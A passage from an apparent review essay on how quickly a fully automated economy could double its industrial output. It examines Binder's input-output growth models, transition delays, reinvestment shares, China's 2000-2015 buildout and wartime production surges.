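This record is evidence that the last few tasks can stay manual for decades, but it comes mostly from robots that could neither see well nor adapt. Binder notes that engineers had to program every movement of these robots in advance, at great expense, and that robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. If poor vision and planning were the main obstacles, better AI could remove them fairly quickly. Inspection and cable work would be good early tests of this,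 because both depend heavily on seeing and adapting.

Robot assembly might not limit growth even if it stays manual. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers. At 2,000 hours per worker a year, that is only 8 to 24 hours of human work per robot. A humanoid running day and night would work that many hours in a day or less. A few hundred thousand people assembling robots by hand could supply tens of millions of them a year.

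Labour is more likely to run short in construction. Construction makes up almost a fifth of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and its work moves from site to site, where conditions vary more than on a production line. Conditions also vary in repairs to old plant. FANUC's factories are therefore an encouraging guide to how much of robot production can be automated, but they provide little evidence on whether machines could also wire a new factory.

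## Getting from today's economy to fast growth

Even if machines could do every job tomorrow, industry would take much longer to double the first time than the second. Today's economy mostly produces consumer goods and services, and it makes too few machines and too little metal for fast growth. That is why electricity generation in Binder's model takes about four years to double the first time and about two the second.

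### A fast-growing sector inside a slow economy

Binder uses a simple model to show where the extra time goes. Investors build a fully automated sector next to the existing economy, which stays the same size and hands over a share s of its GDP each year in machines, buildings and materials. The new sector reinvests all its own output and grows at the maximum growth rate g. If Y is the GDP of the existing economy and K is the new sector's capital, then

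dK/dt = gK + sY, and so K = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1).

Suppose the new sector needs k years' worth of output as capital, so that it produces K/k a year. Total output has doubled once K/k equals Y, which happens after

t = ln(1 + gk/s)/g years.

The table shows the time to the first doubling, in years, when k is 3.

| Share of GDP handed over (s) | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
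| 1% | 15.0 | 8.7 | 5.7 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

About 13% of American GDP now goes into new structures, equipment and housing, so Binder treats that as a rough upper limit on the share s. At a growth rate of 0.6, cutting the share from 1% to 0.1% delays the doubling by only 3.8 years, the time the new sector takes to grow tenfold.

With a share of 13% and a growth rate of 0.6, the first doubling takes 4.5 years, the second 1.8 and the third 1.4. The new sector grows quickly from the start, but after two years it produces only 17% as much as the existing economy.

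The values of 3 for k and 0.6 for g aren't quite consistent. A sector that needs capital worth three years of its output can grow by at most a third a year, even if it reinvests everything. For g to be 0.6, k can be at most 1.7, and the first doubling would then take 3.6 years instead of 4.5. Binder takes k from today's economy, which needs more capital per unit of output than the new sector would, so the simple estimate of 4.5 years is probably about a year too long.

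On the other hand, in the model, the existing economy can supply whatever the new sector needs. In reality, machinery and metals would run short at first because they are a small part of today's output.

### The first doubling, industry by industry

In the second part of his series, Binder models this shift with 71 industries because the 398-industry version takes too long to solve. Using fewer industries lowers the model's maximum growth rate from 0.79 to 0.71 per year at emergency utilisation.

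An imaginary planner decides how much each industry makes and where new capital goes. No industry can produce more than its plant allows. Consumption and foreign trade stay as they are today. A single country might grow faster by importing machine tools, but the world as a whole could not.

The planner's ultimate goal hardly affects the result. Whether the planner wants the most electricity or the most shoes in 20 years, the best plan is to move quickly to the fastest-growing mix of industries, stay there for most of the period and switch to the desired product near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long trip saves time by taking the motorway even if it doesn't pass the destination.

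Binder measures progress by the output of utilities, mainly electricity suppliers. The table shows how many years utilities take to reach each multiple of today's output if construction delays are ignored.

| Output of utilities | Free labour, current hours | With robots and computing, current hours | With robots and computing, emergency operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
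| 4 times today's | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times today's | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

In the right-hand column, the third doubling takes 1.1 years, close to the one year that a growth rate of 0.71 implies. By then the economy has nearly reached its fastest-growing mix.

Machinery and primary metals double within months in the model because they start out small. Utilities grow the slowest of the industries that matter for growth, because they are already large and need a lot of capital. Emergency operation helps utilities mostly indirectly. Power stations can't run much longer than they already do, but machine builders and construction crews could supply new stations much faster.

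Electricity is a reasonable measure of industrial size because everything needs energy, but it is a poor measure of living standards. Consumption stays fixed in these results, so households would own no more after the first doubling than they do today.

Building delays slow the start more than they slow steady growth. At emergency utilisation, a one-year lag on all new capital lengthens the first doubling from 2.4 years to 5.6, so each month of lag adds about three months. This is probably because several rounds of building have to follow one another. Builders need more machine-tool plants before they can equip turbine factories, and more turbine factories before they can equip power stations. Binder considers an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years realistic, which would make the first doubling take about four years.

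Reusing existing buildings and machines would help little. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, much of it in housing, shops and offices. Binder let the planner demolish any of it and reuse the components, but this saved at most a few months, even with unrealistically little waste. Most of the capital is still making things that people need, and houses are of little use for building factories. Converting car plants to make humanoid robots, which Todd says is possible, would supply robots sooner, but the electricity supply would still take years to double.

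Binder notes two simplifications with opposite effects. His planner starts with a mature robot workforce, while real builders would still be learning to use one, which would lengthen the transition. But industry will probably have shifted towards automation and capital goods before machines can do everything, which would shorten it. A third simplification makes the results too optimistic, because the planner foresees every shortage and never builds the wrong factory, which no market or government can do.

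### Consumption and reinvestment

The results so far assume that people gain nothing from growth until later. Binder also tried fixed reinvestment shares, where a set share of GDP goes into capital and people consume the rest, with consumption never falling below today's level. The table shows the time to the first doubling of utilities at emergency utilisation, followed by the additional time to the second.

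| Reinvestment share | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 2.4 + 1.5 years | 4.1 + 1.9 years | 5.7 + 2.2 years |
| 50% | 2.6 + 1.9 years | 4.3 + 2.3 years | 5.8 + 2.6 years |
| 30% | 3.8 + 2.8 years | 5.3 + 3.2 years | 6.7 + over 3 years |

Allowing more than about 70% of output to be reinvested would not speed up the first doublings, because businesses such as restaurants and hospitals can't switch to making capital goods such as turbines. Suppose an economy makes 20 units of capital goods and 80 of consumer goods a year, and consumption stays at 80. At first it can invest only 20 units, however much people want to save. If capital-goods output doubles every year, the share of output reinvested rises from 20% to 33%, 50%, 67% and then 80%, so a 70% limit would make no difference until the fourth year.

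Consumption could also rise steadily instead of taking a fixed share. Binder has to delay the rise by a year, because several industries have nothing left for expansion after meeting today's demand. In one of his faster cases, the first doubling then takes 3.2 years, compared with 2.4 if consumption never rises.

The share of output reinvested matters much more later on. Binder calculates that if an economy reinvested half its output, both the economy and the goods and services people receive would double every 20 months. Halving his growth rate of 0.79 per year, which excludes building delays and more expensive mining, gives about the same result. Including both would lengthen the doubling time to a little over two years.

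Today's economy reinvests about a fifth of its output. Davidson told a reader of his note with Hadshar that their estimate implicitly assumes full reinvestment, and that doublings would take five times as long if today's rate continued. The slowdown would be larger than that, because some investment has to replace worn-out capital before the stock can grow. Suppose 7% of an economy's capital wears out each year, and the economy could double every year by reinvesting everything. With full reinvestment, it makes new capital worth 76% of its existing stock each year. With a fifth of that investment, it makes 15%, which leaves 8% for growth after replacements, so doubling takes more than eight years.

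Binder estimates that the first doubling of utilities at this share would take just under six years, not counting construction delays. Part of the difference comes from emergency operation, which immediately raises the output of existing plants.

Nobody knows what share of output people would choose to reinvest. Binder argues that rival countries and companies would reinvest most of their output to keep up with each other, but he accepts that attractive new consumer goods or fear of a catastrophe could lead people to save less. The 50% row is therefore higher than a middle case, because it assumes people are unusually determined to reinvest.

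### People directed by AI

Human workers could speed up early growth. Binder expects prices of physical goods to rise in the early boom, which would bring idle factories back into use and plausibly draw more people into factory work. Davidson and Hadshar argue that AI could raise physical output about tenfold with human workers alone. In their scenario, workers would carry cameras and microphones, and AI systems would watch the work, give advice and coordinate large projects.

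| Source of the gain | Factor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | American labourers earn $13 to $26 an hour, and the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 | Firms two standard deviations above average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
| Office workers moving to manual work | 2 | None given |

The factors multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down. None of the factors is based on an experiment in which AI directed manual workers. Pay differences may reflect location or unpleasant conditions as well as skill. The first two factors may also overlap, since the best firms may be productive partly because they hire the best workers.

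Adding labour without adding machines also raises output less than proportionally. Doubling both the number of workers and their productivity quadruples effective labour, but in the textbook formula, where labour has an exponent of two-thirds, this raises output only 2.5-fold. So even if all three factors were right, the total would be 7.6 rather than 12.

One reader of the note pointed out that metal and chemical plants already run day and night, so better workers could add little to their output. The reader also doubted that the manual workforce could double quickly, because manual workers far outnumber office workers worldwide and many office workers might prefer to live on benefits. Another reader argued that physical skill depends on muscle memory, which spoken instructions can't replace.

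Davidson agreed that it is unclear whether instructions alone could bring workers up to the level of the best, and said that the gain would be spread over years. The gain could also be larger than estimated, because the estimate assumes that productivity follows a bell curve, and exceptional workers may be much better than that implies. Poor countries might gain more than the United States, since their workers and firms have further to catch up.

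A tenfold rise looks far too high for anything that needs a lot of steel or chemicals. A doubling in construction, machine building and repair is easier to believe. In the simple model, if that doubled what the existing economy could supply, from 13% of GDP to 26%, the first doubling would come about a year sooner.

This stage could last a long time. In the interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing organisation METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss a society in which AI makes all the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces do the remaining physical work. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything at a reasonable cost. He expects it to take tens of millions of people, because the odd jobs that robots can't do are scattered across the world's mines, forests and telephone poles.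 Cotra thinks thousands might be enough, alongside millions of robots.

### Who would buy the output?

If machines did all the work, people might have no wages to spend on what the machines made. Binder answers that bringing everyone to the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. This shows that people would want the goods, but not that they could pay for them.

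Automation could well reduce what workers can buy. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly raise growth and lower labour's share of income. Wages could rise or fall, since workers would get a smaller share of a much larger total income.

In the first years, however, most of the additional output would be machinery, metal and buildings, bought by expanding firms. Weak consumer spending would not stop these firms directly, though it could discourage them from investing if they expected nobody to buy the final products. Governments could also be large customers, especially for weapons. Lack of demand is therefore more likely to slow growth after several doublings than to prevent it from starting.

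### Slow adoption

Technology that works can still take years to spread. Lee saw small delivery robots made by the company Starship working well on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon. Six years later the company was much larger, but its robots were still uncommon. He suspects that repairs, human support and thin profits slowed their spread. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first fully capable humanoid to a fleet of 100 million or a billion.

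Lee's range is less pessimistic than it sounds. If producers doubled their output every year from the 16,000 humanoids built in 2025, they would take about 13 years to build a total of 100 million and 16 years to build a billion. In Binder's model, the number of robots reaches hundreds of millions within eight years at emergency utilisation, but only because a planner devotes the whole economy to the effort.

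Cotra and Lee disagree more about where the count should start. Cotra suspects that today's humanoids have good enough bodies but lack good control. If so, better AI could make existing models useful almost at once. Lee thinks their hands are still too crude and the robots break down too often. A robot that needs a new elbow motor every week would not pay for itself, however well AI controlled it.

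Lee also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, restarting the plants might take decades. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on such work while the experts are still there, and that capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

Binder calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when AI will be able to do all human work. He notes that generative AI has spread faster than personal computers or the internet. A speaker in Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040* likewise calls the spread of AI "extraordinarily fast". But people can start using a chatbot without building anything, while robots need factories, spare parts and repair shops.

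Binder's reply also addresses when growth begins, not how fast it is. A rollout lasting 10 to 20 years would make the first doubling much slower than in his model. The simple model answers this better because it doesn't require most firms to adopt robots. A fully automated sector that started at only 0.1% of GDP and grew at 0.6 per year would still match the existing economy in size in 12.5 years.

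### Regulation

Governments could also forbid or restrict the expansion. Binder expects rules to slow it but doubts they could stop it, because an automated industry could be set up almost anywhere and would be very profitable. If one American state banned it, builders would move to another. If the United States refused and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. If both refused, they would still have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology.

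In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill consider why authoritarian states might have an advantage in industrial growth even if they lost the race to develop advanced AI.

Competition would probably make a permanent ban hard to maintain, but a permissive country would at first depend on imported chips and machine tools, including ASML's lithography machines. A few governments could therefore slow its expansion by restricting exports, at least until it learned to make these goods itself.

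The pressure to compete would also be weaker at first than Binder suggests. He writes that a two-year head start would mean four times the production, which is true once output doubles every year. But when his model includes realistic delays, electricity supply has not yet doubled after two years. Governments would have some time to negotiate before the leader was far ahead, although its robot production could grow much faster than its electricity supply.

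### Possible or likely

Vasco Grilo, a reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview, commented that Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but not how likely it is. The transition model adds weight to this comment because rapid early growth requires full automation, a high reinvestment share, short building times and permission to build, and Binder doesn't estimate the probability of any of them.

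*Explosive growth from AI automation* cautions more generally that such predictions apply economic models to conditions far outside those in which anyone has tested them. Binder's transition model does this too, using tables from 2017 to describe an economy in which machinery's share of output rises 16-fold within a few years.

Direct estimates of the likelihood vary widely. Cotra thinks AI systems will more likely than not be able to run and expand their own mines, factories and power plants without any human help within ten years. Lee gives that less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. They disagree mainly about two things that can't be estimated from an input-output table: how soon robots will be capable and reliable enough, and how quickly AI could invent alternatives to them.

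## Checking the estimate against China's buildout from 2000 to 2015

China's industrial expansion after 2000 is an obvious check on a doubling time of one year, because it was huge, recent and peaceful. Heavy industry took several years to double even then, but China consumed much of its output, depended on human workers and ran its plants at ordinary hours. Adjusting for these differences could shorten a five-year doubling time to about a year and a half. China's record is therefore compatible with the estimates for full automation, though it is weak evidence for them.

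### What to compare

Steel, cement and electricity are better measures than GDP because every factory needs them. The World Steel Association publishes crude steel output by country, the US Geological Survey covers cement, and national and international energy agencies report installed power capacity. If one of these grows m-fold in n years, then

doubling time = 0.693 × n/ln(m).

The table shows what different amounts of growth between 2000 and 2015 would mean.

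| Growth over 15 years | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 0.09 | 7.5 years |
| 8-fold | 0.14 | 5 years |
| 32-fold | 0.23 | 3 years |
| 181-fold | 0.35 | 2 years |
| 32,768-fold | 0.69 | 1 year |

China's growth clearly came nowhere near that in the bottom row. The world now mines about 2.5 billion tonnes of iron ore a year. If Chinese steelworks had doubled their ore use every year from 2000 and reached that amount in 2015, they would have used only 76,000 tonnes in 2000, enough for one small mill. Even if their use had doubled every two years, the 2000 figure would have been only 14 million tonnes, very little for a country of more than a billion people.

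An average over 15 years can hide a much faster period. If output grows eightfold but triples in the first five years, its doubling time is 3.2 years in that first period and about seven years afterwards. The fastest five years are better evidence of how fast industry can grow, since slower growth later may only mean that customers stopped ordering.

Steel and cement figures measure yearly output, while power capacity measures a stock of equipment. Output and stock can grow at different rates, as they can for robots. Suppose a country has 10 units of steel in its buildings and machines and produces 1 unit a year. If production doubles every five years and no steel is scrapped, after 15 years production is eight times as high but the stock is six times as large. If production then stops growing, the stock still doubles in less than eight years.

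Power capacity is therefore closest to what Binder's model measures. Steel output also shows how fast steelworks expanded, provided they ran for similar hours throughout. For the capital stock as a whole, *Capital Accumulation, Profit Rates and Cycles in China from 1952 to 2014* (Herrera and Long, 2017) provides a new series for China's productive physical capital.

### What made China's growth possible

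*A Stylized Model of China's Growth Since 1978* (Glawe and Wagner, 2017) describes reforms that started with farming, then turned to manufacturing and later to foreign investment. Migrants from the countryside staffed the new factories, which let China add machines for many years without running short of workers to operate them.

The state also helped to pay for the expansion. *Structural change and industrial linkages* (2024) reviews research that gives a central role to public bank lending, fiscal and monetary policy, and exchange rate management. After the 2008 financial crisis, the government launched a 4 trillion yuan stimulus. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Production structure, income distribution and macroeconomic efficiency*, found that fixed capital investment rose especially fast between 2007 and 2010 and linked this to the stimulus.

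Trade gave China an advantage that the world as a whole would not have, because Chinese firms could buy foreign machine tools and iron ore before domestic suppliers had expanded. They could also copy methods that worked elsewhere. In this respect, China's record may overstate how fast an automated industrial base could grow.

### What slowed it down

The slowdown had more to do with demand and labour than with any physical limit on building. Onishi's *When will China become a zero growth economy?* names overcapacity as one of the biggest reasons for the Chinese stock market crash of 2015. Overcapacity means plants could have made more than customers wanted to buy, so output in those last years understates how fast industry could have grown.

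Li and colleagues emphasise labour. They measured how close China's actual wages and profits came to the best combination its production methods allowed. The figure averaged 97% from 1987 to 2015 but fell to 86% in 2015, with a clear break after 2010. They suggest that China had used up its surplus of rural workers, so wages rose and each additional machine earned less.

Higgins (2023), in *Can China Catch Up with Greece?*, explains why heavy investment can't sustain fast growth in an economy that depends on workers. Suppose capital grows by 14% a year, while the number of workers and their productivity together grow by 8%. In the textbook formula, output then grows by about 10% a year, so after five years each unit of capital produces about 18% less. If 7% of capital wears out each year, the investment share that first produced 14% capital growth then produces only about 10%.

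In the long run, investing more makes such an economy richer but no faster-growing. Higgins therefore calls high investment "a self-limiting path to growth". This limit would not apply under full automation, because investment would also produce the workers. Weak demand could still be a problem, as it was in China, where it left new factories idle even though the country was determined to build.

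### How much of the gap has an explanation

China's buildout should be compared with a slower estimate than Binder's headline doubling time of one year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that, even with robots doing all the work, the growth rate falls to 0.23 per year if plants keep their current hours and consumption cuts growth by about half. At that rate, industry doubles in three years. So if Chinese industry took five years to double, the gap to explain is two years rather than four.

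A rough calculation shows how much each difference might matter. It starts from an illustrative doubling time of five years, not a measured one. Suppose that 7% of capital wears out each year, that China invested half its output, and that a fifth of this investment went into housing. The rest of the investment, 40% of output, then paid for new industrial capital equal to 21% of the existing stock each year, enough to replace the 7% that wore out and expand the stock by 14%. Each row of the table after the first adds one change and keeps the earlier ones.

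| Change | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.14 | 5.0 years |
| Money for housing goes into industry | 0.19 | 3.6 years |
| People consume nothing | 0.46 | 1.5 years |
| Plants run around the clock | 0.64 | 1.1 years |
| New capital takes six months to start producing | 0.50 | 1.4 years |

Consumption makes the largest difference by far. Longer hours help less, and delays cancel most of that gain. The last row slightly understates growth, because China's own building delays already slow the growth in the first row.

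The final doubling time doesn't depend heavily on the starting one, which greatly weakens the sceptic's objection. Raising the starting doubling time from 3.5 to seven years raises the final one only from 1.1 to 1.7 years.

Still, the calculation is more of a consistency check than a test. It effectively repeats the capital turnover estimate with different numbers, and still assumes that the whole economy can switch to making capital goods. The 40% gain from longer hours comes from Binder's American model, though steelworks and power stations in China already ran day and night. The calculation also assumes that output per unit of capital stays constant, which full automation is supposed to achieve.

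The need for human workers is the hardest difference to measure. Besides housing migrants, China had to train them and build roads, schools and shops for them. It began with a surplus of rural labour, so worker shortages probably slowed the buildout mostly towards the end of the period.

### Faster growth in peace and war

Japan and South Korea are the closest comparisons for a whole industrial base. Both industrialised quickly in peacetime, and either could have had a faster five-year period than China. That would change the sceptic's number but not the main argument, because both countries also depended on human workers and imported equipment. Small countries can grow especially fast by importing equipment, since their orders take up little of the world's machine-building capacity.

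China's solar factories buy glass, aluminium and electricity from a much larger economy, so even if their output doubled every year, that would not show that glassworks, smelters and power stations could do the same. Output of a single product can grow much faster than heavy industry as a whole, as it has in the recent booms in lithium, nickel and four-legged robots.

Production has grown even faster during some wars. Denain and Rivière compared growth in yearly production before and after sudden increases in demand. The doubling times in the table follow from their figures.

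| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 3.1 years | 8 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 9 months | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 2.5 years | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about none | 4.65-fold | – | 5 months |
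| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about none | 1.7-fold | – | 16 months |
| Drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 6.6 years | 2.5 years |

Denain and Rivière conclude that demand shocks speed up production growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. This range leaves out synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing, and drones, where the factor was only 1.2.

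The factor is the ratio of two yearly multipliers. Fighter production went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold, and 2.8/1.25 is 2.2. The continuous growth rate rose much more, from 0.22 to 1.03 per year. Multiplying the earlier growth rate by 2.2 would give 0.49 per year, a doubling time of 17 months instead of eight.

These wartime factors are a poor fit for China's industry as a whole. They are for single products, many of them made in converted car factories, and the steelworks and power stations that supplied those factories did not have to double every few months. Production also fell sharply once the fighting ended, so nobody learned how long such growth could have continued. If the factors did apply to China, an industry that doubles every five years would have its annual growth of 1.15-fold multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2, which would give a doubling time of 9 to 18 months.

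Denain and Rivière's forecasts show how past growth rates can mislead. If demand for robots surges at the end of 2027, applying the historical growth factors gives 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. When they instead consider how quickly firms could build factories and make precision gearboxes, they find 5 to 10 million plausible and anything above 15 million unlikely without unusual luck. They also note that the historical cases could be too pessimistic, because robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour would attract far more money than tanks or shells did.

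### Input-output calculations for China

A direct test would calculate China's maximum growth rate the way Binder calculated the American one, but he said in a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion* that he could not find reliable Chinese data. He expects China's rate to be somewhat higher than the American rate, because Chinese industry uses more labour and so should need less capital per unit of output.

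Simpler calculations count only the inputs that production uses up. If a dollar of output uses up 63 cents of inputs, reinvesting the whole dollar buys enough inputs for $1.58 of output in the next round, or 58% growth. The table gives results from two sources. Xu's *The Least Eigenvalue of the Input Coefficients Matrix* uses tables with three industries, and Vienneau's (2014) blog post *Even if workers could live on air* uses much more detailed tables for 2001. Xu reports the inputs needed per unit of output, and the growth figures follow from those.

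| Country | Growth per round (Xu) | Growth per round (Vienneau) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 58% (1995) | 54% |
| South Korea | – | 73% |
| Japan | 69% (1980) | 103% |
| United States | 106% (1967) | 107% |

China comes last in both columns, contrary to what Binder expects. This is because its industries used more materials and services per dollar of output. But these calculations leave out furnaces, machines and buildings, so they can't test whether China needs less capital.

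They also can't give a doubling time, because both assume that a round of production takes one year and the tables don't show how long a round takes. If it took six months, growth of 58% per round would become 150% a year. Vienneau's results for all countries and regions range from 5% to 145%, far too wide a spread to reflect real differences in how fast industry could copy itself.

Li and colleagues do include fixed capital. They divide China's economy into three parts, which make fixed capital, other inputs and consumer goods, and calculate the highest profit rate if wages were zero. In this kind of model, that rate equals the maximum growth rate. The rate fell between 1987 and 2015 as China used more fixed capital. This resembles the long decline Binder found in American tables, and it suggests any advantage China had from labour-intensive methods was shrinking.

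Their capital figures are estimates, because China publishes input-output tables but not the matrices that show which industries buy which capital goods. The United States and Japan publish both. *Linear Theory of Fixed Capital and China's Economy*, an earlier book by team member Li, also estimated these figures and used them to calculate China's fastest growth path for 1995 to 2000. Nobody appears to have added robots, longer hours and building delays to Chinese tables. Doing so would show whether the world's largest manufacturer could double its industrial base as fast as Binder's American model implies.

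### Magnus Vinding's doubts

The writer Magnus Vinding argues that economic growth has fallen by almost half even though machines have outperformed people at more and more tasks for decades. He sees no reason for growth to jump suddenly when machines take over the remaining tasks, since they already do much of the work and face many of the bottlenecks that hold growth back.

Vinding doubts that the number of robots will ever double in a year or less, though he doesn't expect it to stay small. He used a growth rate of about 12% a year for industrial robots, and noted that at this rate a single year's production would exceed everything made up to 20 years earlier. That is correct, because production grows 9.6-fold in 20 years, while everything made by the start of that period adds up to about 9.3 times the starting year's production.

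In an online debate, his opponent replied that the growth of today's robots is a poor guide to the growth of machines that can do general work. In 1975, for example, a forecaster would have learned more by asking when personal computers would overtake other office equipment than by extending their past growth rate. A factory could also produce a skilled robot in days, while a person takes about 20 years to raise and train.

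Vinding answered that a sudden switch would happen only if the new machines overtook people at many tasks at once. If they did so one task at a time, firms would adopt them gradually and growth could stay close to familiar rates. This is a strong argument against expecting growth to jump as soon as a robot passes a test of general ability. It is weaker against estimates that assume full automation, because past machines always left some essential work to people, whose numbers could not double in a year.

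The disagreement is therefore partly about how abruptly the need for workers would end. Gradual automation could spread the acceleration over decades, as in Jones and Tonetti's slower projection, without lowering the speed that industry could eventually reach. The growth of four-legged robots is some early evidence against relying on the trend for factory robots, but the industry making them is still tiny, and its growth is weak evidence of how fast steelworks and power stations could expand.

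## Faster growth from redesigned production and learning

Today's production methods suit an economy where workers are expensive and borrowing is cheap. Full automation would reverse both conditions. Binder estimates that choosing methods suited to the new conditions could shorten the doubling time from about a year to between four and eight months, using only technology that exists or once existed. New technology could speed up growth further, but it is harder to predict how quickly, because the evidence comes mostly from industries that grew over decades.

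### What producers would change

A steelmaker that pays $30 an hour for labour and 5% a year for finance will buy an expensive machine that lasts 30 years and replaces a few workers. In the third part of his series, published in May 2026, Binder estimates that robots and computing could do a worker's job for about 8% of today's wage, but machinery would be much more valuable. If machinery can produce an equal amount of new machinery within a year, nobody will want to use it for a project that returns 5%.

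The table shows growth rates when producers adapt. All the rates assume emergency utilisation, include robots and computing, and allow for building delays shortened by automation. They leave out consumption and the rising cost of mining and fuel.

| Production methods | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without offices and services for human staff | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
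| Also with better management, cheaper equipment and more labour per machine | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 to 6.5 months |
| Some older methods, without offices and services for human staff | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| More older methods, also with better management and cheaper equipment | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

### Offices and other costs of employing people

Binder first removes offices, staff lunches, payroll systems and most other things that firms need only because they employ people. He also cuts the cost of vehicles and industrial buildings by 10%, since they would no longer need driver's cabs, washrooms or car parks. Offices account for the largest saving, followed by administrative services.

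Binder has more confidence in this change than in the other three. The hardest costs to divide are law, accounting and consulting, because an automated firm would still need audits and investment decisions but not employment lawyers. He calls his split of the costs a crude estimate. Robots would need space for charging and repairs, which could offset some of the savings.

### Bringing average plants closer to the best

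Among American manufacturers, a plant at the 90th percentile produces roughly 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Some of that gap reflects location, pricing or errors in the data, which better management can't fix. Binder uses a study by Bloom and colleagues (2019), which attributes about a third of the spread to management, research, computing and workers' education. He assumes AI could provide all four, which would give a typical manufacturer a gain of just over 10%. He assumes a 10% gain for other industries.

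This is far smaller than Davidson and Hadshar's two- to fourfold gain from AI direction. Binder also assumes half of the gain only saves labour, which is worth little once labour is cheap. If the other half cut every input by 6%, growth in the earlier two-industry example would rise from 0.56 to 0.61 per year. This would help, but halving the doubling time would require a much larger gain.

### Equipment built to wear out sooner

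Other equipment, like solar panels, would not need to last as long in a fast-growing economy. An economy that doubles every year grows more than a billionfold in 30 years, so making a machine last that long would waste material that could build more machines now.

Suppose a factory can buy a press that costs $100,000 and lasts 30 years, or a lighter one that costs $80,000 and lasts 10 years. The table shows how much each press must earn a year to cover its price and the return its owner could get elsewhere.

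| Return available elsewhere | 30-year press | Ten-year press |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | $6,400 | $10,200 |
| 70% a year | $70,000 | $56,000 |

The durable press is cheaper today, while the lighter one is cheaper in a fast-growing economy.

To estimate how quickly cheaper equipment would wear out, Binder assumes that today's designs are the best choice at 5% interest. Making a $100 machine 1% cheaper would then save 5 cents a year in interest. The extra wear must cost about 5 cents a year too, because if it cost less, firms would already have made the change. At a return of 70%, the same change saves 70 cents a year and still costs about 5 cents in wear.

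Extending this reasoning to large changes gives implausibly flimsy equipment, so Binder sets a limit for each type. For example, foundations must support a given load, and cables must carry a given current. The limits are Claude's estimates and aren't based on measurements. At these limits, cheaper equipment alone would raise the growth rate from 0.68 to just under 0.85 per year. About half of the gain comes from structures. Computers could need a third less capital, but this would add less than 0.005 to the growth rate.

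Binder is unsure whether engineers could reach these limits, though he thinks a 10% saving on everything is probably conservative. The idea works best for buildings and other things that now last for decades. Suppose a $100 machine loses 10% of its value a year, while a $90 version loses 20%. At a return of 70%, the first costs $80 a year and the second costs $81, so the cheaper machine has no advantage. Machines that run day and night may already wear out that fast.

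### More labour and fewer machines

Suppose a modern steel mill has $50 million more machinery than an older design with the same output, but needs 400 fewer workers. Those workers would cost $24 million a year at $60,000 each, so the modern mill is the better choice today. At Binder's prices, about 100 robots and three servers could replace them for a little over $4 million. An automated economy would save nearly $46 million of capital by choosing the older design.

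How far firms would switch from machines to labour depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. An elasticity of 0.5 means that a 10% fall in the price of labour, relative to machines, leads firms to use about 5% more labour per machine. If the relative price fell to 8% of today's, labour per machine would rise 3.5-fold. A firm that now spends two-thirds of its combined labour and machinery budget on labour would then need about half as much machinery per unit of output.

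Binder's model gives a similar result, in which half of all industries cut their machinery per unit of output by more than half. He warns against taking the numbers too seriously, because studies of this elasticity cover small wage changes, and he applies their estimates to a fall in wages of more than 90%. Robots also take time to build, so a larger robot workforce adds to the delays.

### Recipes from 1947

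Old American production methods provide a check on this that doesn't rely on an elasticity. The maximum growth rate calculated from the 1947 tables is more than twice that from the 2017 tables, because industry in 1947 needed less capital per unit of output. Productivity has risen a great deal since then, but mainly in output per worker, which matters little when workers are cheap.

Jones and Tonetti found that machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people in the American industries they studied, which gave firms a strong reason to replace workers with machines.

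Binder imagines each year's economy as an island with its own production methods. An automated economy using only 1947 methods would have no robots or chips, so the 2017 island supplies robots and computing to the others. The islands also trade any product that has changed little, such as electricity or aluminium, and a computer program picks the cheapest method for each from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Choosing the 1972 method for aluminium also means using the 1972 inputs that came with it, including construction and legal services.

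Only 97 of the 398 industries make products that Binder considers comparable with older ones. He is most confident about those he can count in physical units, such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours. Using older methods for only the products counted in physical units, and removing the costs of human staff, gives a growth rate of 1.12 per year. To reach 1.69 to 1.84, he must include products that have changed somewhat and others he can compare only by inflation-adjusted sales. He also adds the gains from better management and cheaper equipment. He leaves out the elasticity calculation because the older methods already use more labour.

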